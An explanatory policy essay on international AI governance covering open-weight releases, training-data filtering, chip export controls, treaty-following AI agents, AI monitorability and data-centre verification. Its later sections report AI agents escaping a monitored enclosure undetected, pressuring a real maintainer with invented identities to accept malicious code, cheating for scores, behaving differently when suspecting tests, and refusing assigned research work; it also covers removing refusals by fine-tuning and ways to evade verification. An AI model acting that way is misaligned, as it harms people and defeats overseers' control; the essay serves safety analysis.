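Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor their use, because questions and answers don't pass through its servers. It cannot recall the model because nobody can reach every copy, and a corrected version helps only if users choose to switch to it. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can cheaply train them away, as Patell and Guest noted, because safety training usually suppresses a model's knowledge without erasing it.

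A government therefore cannot honestly promise that nobody will misuse a model its companies have published, but it can still make some narrower promises.

| Promise | Could a government keep it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody will use our companies' published models for attacks | No |
| Our own armed forces and spies will not use them for attacks | Yes, if it controls its agencies |
| Our companies will leave dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish | Only for as long as the knowledge stays out |
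| Our companies will not publish models above an agreed level of ability | Yes, but it could not undo a breach |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering a dangerous subject out of a model's training data makes the model harder to corrupt than training it to refuse to discuss the subject. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An AI system compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology that might help a weapon-maker, and a program flagged any training document containing at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents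 in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they used versions that made guessing harder. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

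The main result was that the filtered models resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training (each step is one small adjustment of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens of biology text. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on harmless text broke the best competing safeguard but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

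O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run a few hundred could probably run thousands more. They think the harder part would be finding good text to train on. The stand-in materials they used, including the test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, which might stop an individual but would hardly stop a government.

The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, so it is uncertain whether the method would work as well in a model hundreds of times larger. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with that problem, but no defence withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts that appear in few documents. It has been much less successful at preventing toxic language, which a model can produce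 without special knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than facts about viruses, because much of the skill is ordinary programming. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, while trying to preserve the model's general coding skill.

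Moonshot's own test involves finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled setting. The published model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. The predecessor scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it reduced the 57.5-point gain the model would otherwise have made over its predecessor by only about a sixth.

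One likely reason is that Moonshot started filtering late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering probably left in place what K3 had already learnt. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 the strongest open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the leading American models. K3 helped them develop attacks without refusing.

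Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a real restraint, adopted without a treaty, but it is relative to the frontier. As closed models get better at hacking, the policy allows Moonshot to release open weights that are better at hacking too.

### How long a limit on closed models lasts

How long a limit on closed models stays useful depends on how far open models lag behind them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because the model's score had not changed. Other leading open models were roughly two to six months behind at release. The true gap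 may be longer, since companies could have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. For Chinese models, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months.

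Suppose that on 1 January the leading American companies agree to offer a new hacking capability only to vetted customers. If AISI's gap holds, anyone could download a similar capability between May and August. The delay would give software companies valuable time to find and fix flaws, but the limit would do little after that. Freezing closed models would not solve the problem either, because open models would catch up and then pass them. Current American policy has this weakness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones.

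The gap between leading developers and followers can change. Some followers narrow it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the leaders stopped improving or guarded their answers better, followers who depend on those answers would slow down. Governments can also try to widen the gap by restricting access to chips.

### Chip export controls

Because weights are easy to copy, governments use export controls to limit the spread of AI indirectly, by requiring a licence to ship the processors that developers need to train models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China in this way since October 2022 and has widened the rules several times.

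The rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries, which appeared to be legal. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as a result.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or a few other countries, including Russia and Iran. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. Chips already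 installed abroad can also fall under the rule if the operator starts renting them to such customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that were already providing this service have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to five countries where American officials fear diversion.

The same rule abolished an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American policy therefore tries to control who can make powerful models but does much less to control who can have existing ones.

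Early reports suggest that the restriction on renting matters. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the company as saying this could become a year or longer if it lost all access to foreign data centres. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of leading open models and each new one arrived two months behind the frontier. With releases every six months, the gap would grow from two months to eight, for an average of five. With yearly releases, it would grow from two months to fourteen, for an average of eight. The delay would therefore add about three months, on average, to the time gained by limiting closed models, or more if each new open model also arrived further behind.

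Nobody could have observed this effect yet, because the rule was only a week old when the sources spoke. The delay also depends on a complete loss of access, but the US government will consider licences case by case. Other companies may be less affected. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that some of the others are adapting their systems to Huawei's chips.

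Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation is another way round the chip rules, since it lets a developer with fewer chips gain some of its rivals' progress. American companies have tightened their defences. One source told The Business Times that the tighter defences had helped to delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvement in Kimi K3.

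Controls of this kind do not need the other side's consent, so they are quick to impose but a poor basis for an agreement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased US review of some chip sales to China in January 2026, and in November the US government tightened the rules on renting chips. China's foreign ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". Widening the gap may therefore reduce the goodwill that a joint rule on releases would need.

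### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of openness care most about who gets to use AI and on whose terms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and that they make it harder for a government to control access to information.

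Open weights also help researchers. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does inside a network, which is difficult when a company allows access only through its own website. Open weights also make it less likely that a few firms will control the most capable systems, which matters to anyone who fears that aligned AI would concentrate power.

The strongest disagreement is over security. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

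Both sides are partly right, but they are often discussing different models. A farmer's crop app or a speech model for a small language does not need the strongest hacking ability, so a rule that restricted only the most dangerous capabilities would preserve most of these benefits. The arguments about defence and monopoly are harder to accommodate, since defenders want tools as good as the attackers' and rivals want models as good as the leader's. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

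### Must agreement come before release?

An agreement about who may have a particular model needs to come before its weights are public, but some controls can still work after release. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to run such a model would have to rent servers, whose owners could watch for abuse. This control may weaken as smaller models improve. Z.AI says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion.

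Governments can also prosecute people who misuse a model and reduce the harm it can do. For hacking, reducing harm mostly means repairing software, so a published model may become less dangerous as the flaws it can find are fixed. Biology has fewer such fixes, and a model that could really help someone make a pathogen might remain dangerous for decades. The case for reaching agreement before release is therefore much stronger for biological knowledge, where the evidence for filtering is also best.

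A rule on releases would be much easier to verify than most arms control agreements, because foreign governments could download a published model and test it themselves. They would not need inspectors, and the transparency-security trade-off would hardly arise. The rule would require reliable tests, before publication, of what a model can do, including after users have modified it, but it would not require anyone to solve alignment. A government could detect most breaches within days, but it could only punish them, not reverse them, and it might struggle to trace weights that somebody had stolen or posted anonymously.

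The rule would also need to bind every country with developers near the frontier. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed leaders, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If only American companies had held back, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the best open model, while restraint by Chinese companies alone would have widened the gap from three months to about six.

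## AI agents built to obey treaties

Governments can enforce a rule against publishing dangerous models even if nobody has solved alignment, but it is harder for them to make reliable promises about what their AI agents will do. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks on its own by browsing the web, running code or using other software. If a government hands much of its spying, trade and military planning to such agents, its promises are only as reliable as the agents' obedience. This is the strongest argument that technical control must come before international governance.

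### The secret dividend

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe argued in 2022 that companies and states can act only through agents, who until recently were always people. He reasoned that if one side cannot show that its agents will carry out an agreement without working around the terms that hurt its interests, the other side has little reason to sign.

In his example, two firms, X and Y, lead the race to build AI that can match people at most tasks. They consider splitting the profits if both take some minimum safety measures, so that neither has to cut corners to win. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to maximize the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt any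 legal proceedings X brought. X foresees these risks and refuses the deal.

This can happen without Y's managers ordering it or even knowing about it. The agent causes the trouble by serving its owner too well, so training it to be more loyal would not help.

O'Keefe's remedy is for both firms to use only "law-following" agents, instruct them to treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, examine how the firms train them. If the wording is unclear, the agents would have to follow the more restrictive reading. He thought such a deal would probably still have gaps but would give both firms much more assurance. Unlike states, however, the firms have courts above them.

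### What a treaty-following agent is

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a named treaty. An "AI-guiding treaty" is the text the agents follow, together with the institutions that support it. The agents have no legal duties of their own. The treaty works as a technical limit on them, much like the written principles AI companies already use to train their models. The parties might agree, for example, that their agents will not attack certain infrastructure, support coups or automate AI research at an uncontrollable speed.

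An AI agent not built to obey treaties could break one because an outsider has hijacked it or because it ignores what its government wants. It could also be a "henchman", an agent so devoted to its government's interests that it breaks the treaty whenever that seems useful. Henchmen are especially bad for trust because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone ordered the violation, and a government that meant to comply could not prove it.

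Human officials break treaties too, but some refuse immoral orders or talk to journalists, and many fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. A henchman agent would have little reason to refuse, leak or fear punishment. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated a task to AI, and AI systems complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did.

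If the agents refuse to break the rules, rivals have less need for intrusive checks on what officials order, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Agents could also make a leading state's promise to share future wealth from AI more believable. Without them, a lagging state may expect the leader to drop that promise once its lead becomes overwhelming.

### How an agent would check an action

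Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way to build such an agent, using models that write out their reasoning before they act. Imagine a treaty that forbids agents to "impair" the other side's missile-warning systems, and a government that tells its agent to gather information about a foreign military network. The agent would work through these steps:

1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in each planned step. Gathering information seems lawful, but one step might overload a server that supports the warning radars.
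2. It finds the relevant article and considers the plausible meanings of "impair".
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the step is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the parties accept.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to do the job.

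The accepted risk of a breach on each action would have to be very low. If the parties allow a 1% chance of a breach on each doubtful action, an agent that takes 500 such actions in a year will commit about five breaches on average, with less than a 1% chance of committing none. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect an agent to make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At 100,000 decisions, even a one-in-a-million risk on each gives an agent almost a 10% chance of at least one breach a year. But a very cautious agent would refuse a lot of useful work, and full legal research before every action would use too much computing power. They suggest that agents could learn when to stop and check, as people do, or reuse the answers to earlier questions.

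Getting AI agents to obey treaties is probably harder than giving them the legal skill to interpret them. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The judges gave them average to superior marks, although they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could correctly describe how a lawyer establishes an unwritten rule of international law, but had not used that method to reach their own answers. Newer models probably have better legal skills, but a rival state reading an agent's explanation would still not know whether it was the real reason for the action. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states might accept agents that reliably reach the right conclusions, whatever method they use.

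### Whose reading of the treaty?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the standard rules for reading a treaty. An interpreter takes the ordinary meaning of the words in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers how the parties have applied the treaty since. An agent could follow these rules, but evidence about what states have done is scattered and easy to fake. A government could change how agents read a treaty by flooding the internet with false accounts of how others apply it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely only on authenticated records.

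Honest disagreement over what a treaty means is harder to avoid. A government's lawyers usually pick a defensible reading that suits their employer, and a government would probably want its AI agents to do the same. Two rivals' agents would then apply the same article differently, and each side might think the other was cheating.

The parties could reduce this danger by writing their own rules of interpretation, which the Vienna Convention allows, and by giving a tribunal the final word. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance. Because agents can quickly read very long texts, the drafters could write separate rules for particular military bases or undersea cables and close many loopholes before anyone tried to use them. But longer texts can contain more contradictions, and negotiators are often short of time. The parties might also withdraw if the tribunal strayed too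 far from what they wanted.

### Who answers for a breach

A clever agent might reason that a treaty binds states and that, as neither a party nor an official, it is free to act. This uncertainty about its legal status could also help a government that wanted to avoid blame.

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its official bodies do, even when they disobey instructions, and for what others do under its direction or control. According to the commission's commentary, an act of state must also involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude from this that the present law does not cover AI agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the word "some" is broad enough to include them, because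 people set up the agents, instruct them and keep them running.

The proposal for treaty-following agents would treat them as instruments of the state and not as legal persons, because personhood in international law might take some of the blame away from the government that deployed them. Its simplest recommendation is for the treaty to make each party responsible for its agents' actions. The proposal acknowledges a tension in saying that a state controls an agent that may act lawlessly, but argues that the state has control because it supplies the computers and could switch the agent off. However, being able to switch an agent off is of little help if it can do the damage before anyone notices.

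If states were clearly responsible for what their AI agents do, victims would know whom to blame and governments would have a reason to be careful. States are already responsible for their soldiers, who sometimes break the laws of war, so they could make an agreement about agents before the agents obey perfectly. But thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once, which soldiers rarely do, and a rival could easily think the mistake was ordered.

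A government could also evade a treaty by keeping its own agents obedient and leaving the forbidden work to a friendly company's agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly set this problem aside, but they suggest that a treaty could require states to regulate private agents at home, or hold states responsible for every agent operating from their territory. Open-weight models would make it risky for states to accept that responsibility, since users can retrain a downloaded model to ignore the treaty.

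### Is the deployed agent the one that passed inspection?

A treaty-following agent would refuse an official's order to breach a treaty, so rivals no longer need to know whether one was given. Instead they need to know that the agent still follows treaties and that other agents aren't doing the work in its place.

After foreign inspectors approve an agent, the government could deploy a different one. Technical checks, such as devices that record which model ran, might show that the weights have not changed. But the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools, so inspectors would also have to examine those. The agents that matter most would often be working on secret military networks, where inspection would again involve a trade-off between transparency and security.

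Developers also replace their models often, so each approval would soon be out of date. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest requiring all agents to connect regularly to a certified server that could audit their legal judgements or supply the treaty's limits directly. This would work across generations of models, but a government would have to trust the server with its own agents' decisions, and the server would be an attractive target for attackers.

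A rival also has to know that an agent behaves in the field as it did in the test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 24% of the episodes of real use that OpenAI examined. Writing down a suspicion does not prove that a model changed its behaviour, but the difference makes a good test result weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in the field.

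According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting its Mythos model work widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were monitoring its use. Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concludes from similar concerns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that checks must be continuous and that rivals must design them together. Dong notes that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. But China will not readily accept tests built around American companies' models, and an open Chinese pledge without outside checks does not reassure Washington.

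### How well developers control agents now

"Alignment is not solved", the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers therefore use monitors, often other AI models, to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

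The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An agent that can plan a treaty breach without writing anything down leaves its monitor less to read. In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, even though the researchers had turned its safeguards off. A newer model that AISI did not name succeeded less often, at 32%, and the monitor caught almost all the most complicated escapes. Monitoring still works,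 but an inspector could not rely on it alone.

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes agents that acted against real people, outside a simulation and without instructions to misbehave. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

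The incident is limited evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them in one connected episode. AISI had switched off the companies' filters against hacking, the exercise was sometimes impossible to solve as described, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Unlike OpenAI's agents in another incident, these agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI was also unsure to what extent the agents knew that the people were real.

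The October follow-up weakens the last two excuses. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers returned Mythos 5 to the same situation and told it that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and it attacked about as often as before. Sometimes it agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. A treaty-following agent has to recognise a breach and then refuse to commit it, and Mythos 5 sometimes did only the first. When Anthropic replayed the episode with other models as well, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three others, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

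Other tests show equally large differences between models. In a December 2026 comparison by the security company Gray Swan, summarised in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In a test of resistance to planted instructions, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against one Google model and 94.3% against one Nvidia model. The lowest figures are encouraging, but 0.8% is still 8,000 times the one-in-a-million rate in the earlier calculation. That comparison with the earlier rate is rough, because testers choose situations that tempt a model to cheat, and most of an agent's work involves no such temptation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for sabotage of research and found no confirmed cases, though two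 of the models often refused to do the work.

Whether a model can learn to obey a treaty also depends on how far its training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, reported that it sometimes carries over well. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour almost disappeared in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on examples that resembled the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that developers should teach agents a treaty's purpose and principles instead of drilling them on a list of banned acts. But in December Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour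 only in narrow contexts. So broad training can work in an experiment, but developers cannot yet rely on it as a treaty would require.

### Which promises need obedient agents

Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for their plan and intend it for more capable agents that may come soon. Until then, states can still make many promises about AI, because only some depend on how agents behave.

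| Promise | Does it need obedient agents? |
|---|---|
| We will run no more than an agreed number of AI chips | No, because inspectors can count chips |
| Only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons | No, as long as officials keep AI out of the decision |
| We will pay you a fixed sum every year from our AI earnings | Hardly, because you would notice a missing payment |
| We will pay you a tenth of our AI profits | Partly, because agents could hide profits, as in O'Keefe's example |
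| Our agents will not attack your power grid | Yes, unless we keep them off foreign networks |
| Our AI will refuse to help us design certain weapons, even if we order it to | Yes, and you would need proof that we cannot replace it |

A government can often move a promise up this table by keeping AI out of the task, as with nuclear launches. For example, it can promise not to send agents into foreign networks at all. It then loses the work the agents would have done, and that loss grows as governments rely on agents more. A state that had already handed most of its intelligence gathering to agents would have to rebuild an intelligence service staffed by people before it could keep that promise.

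## Checking how data centres are used

Inspectors can count AI chips, but most rules governments might want concern what the chips are used for. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The owner also has good reason to keep inspectors away from the computers, which hold its most valuable secrets.

So far governments have mostly relied on developers' own accounts of how they use data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, warns that such reports do not replace outside verification.

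### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how outsiders could check these reports. They interviewed 18 experts and adapted a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear safeguards. They consider only large-scale work, which they define as work that occupies thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Anyone who owns or uses that many chips would confidentially declare them and describe the work they did, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

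- The declared work happened as the owner described it.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

If all four are true, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale. Each rules out a different way of cheating. An owner might lie about a job, declare a forbidden one and hope nobody notices, run a secret job on known chips, or build a secret site.

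A cheat will choose whichever of these methods is least likely to be caught. Suppose that inspectors would catch a false description 95% of the time, a forbidden model 90%, a secret job at a known site 80% and a secret site 30%. Their chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 30%, and better tools for the other three tasks would not raise it. A cheat could also spread one violation over several methods, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each.

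Verification schemes track chips because the other inputs to AI are harder to monitor. Electricity has too many other uses to be a reliable sign of AI work, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors could not find them.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so using several would provide backup.

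| Source | What it could show | How it could fail | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of which code, data and model produced a result | A hacker breaks the feature, or the manufacturer hides a flaw in it | Basic versions are common, but probably too weak to stop a government |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Encryption hides the data, and the fastest links are hard to reach | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
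| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the chips did more work than the owner declared | Estimates are rough, so smaller jobs disappear in the error | Needs research, and perhaps millions of devices |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Only a few loyal or closely watched people know | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff agree on a lie and tell it well | Could start soon |
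| Intelligence services | Any breach, including a hidden site | The other side hides it well, and third countries cannot easily check the claim | States already use them to monitor treaties |

Chip features would give the clearest view of how a data centre is used. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic.

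These features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A treaty between the United States and China would add another difficulty, since each government would have to trust records signed by chips that the other side's companies might have designed.

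Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that both governments can examine and attach to existing chips. But they could also hide tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use one simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

Gathering evidence from people requires no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. The papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly, so that a state could not easily silence them. If each person who knew of a breach had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20.

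Evidence from people also strengthens the technical checks. For example, a government that wanted to secretly introduce a flawed design into a chip factory would need help from engineers there, any of whom might reveal the plan.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the code and data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors could then choose some of these intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on computers they trust and see whether they get nearly the same result. They could check a model's answers to users in a similar way.

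How many checks they need depends on how much of the record is false, and hardly at all on the size of the record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1% of its work. Catching a developer who misreports 1% would take about 300 checks.

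The developer will not want to send its model to a foreign government's computers. One solution is a small data centre that both sides can secure. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, and the developer controls the building and what leaves it, so little more than the inspectors' verdict gets out.

Two technical problems remain. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. A developer might also invent a convincing record of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries, but the tests need more work.

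Even a perfect version of this method checks only what the developer declares. A developer who truthfully describes two thirds of its work and leaves out the rest would pass.

### Adding up the chip time

To find work that the owner has left out, inspectors can estimate how much the chips could have done and subtract what the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. This is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40% of their top speed over 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds. Their total output is

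10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,780,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The owner declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the inspectors confirm it by re-running samples. That leaves 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the unexplained computation would be enough to train such a model in secret.

The gap does not prove that the owner trained one. The owner could reply that the chips averaged only 26% of their top speed, which would make the figures balance. To test that claim, inspectors would check whether declared jobs took longer than they should have, whether chips drew more power than those jobs needed, or whether the pattern of power use did not fit them.

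Larger sites need more precise sensors. At full speed these 10,000 chips could do 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a hidden job of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 13% of their capacity. Inspectors who know the average speed to within a few percentage points would probably notice it. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same job would take up 1.3% of capacity and could easily go unnoticed within the measurement error. The IAEA has the same difficulty with plutonium at very large plants, but its inspectors can often measure the material again. Inspectors can't measure past chip use after the fact, so the sensors have to be in place from the start.

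Nobody yet knows how well these checks would work against an owner determined to cheat. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the owner isn't trying to hide it. No published study measures how often power monitoring alone would raise a false alarm.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making some violations impractical instead of trying to measure them. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry written answers to users, but not the much larger amount of data that thousands of chips exchange when training one model. This method needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't need to see any code. But it would become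 less effective if methods for training over slow connections improved.

### Fingerprinting what leaves the building

A secret computing job is of limited use if its results cannot leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a device that records everything passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world, without showing the contents to inspectors.

For each batch of data, the device calculates a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. Later the inspectors choose some of the hashes and require the developer to bring the original data to a secure facility. Computers there check whether the data matches the hashes and whether the declared work would have produced it. The developer cannot substitute more harmless-looking data by then, because any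 change to the data would change the hash.

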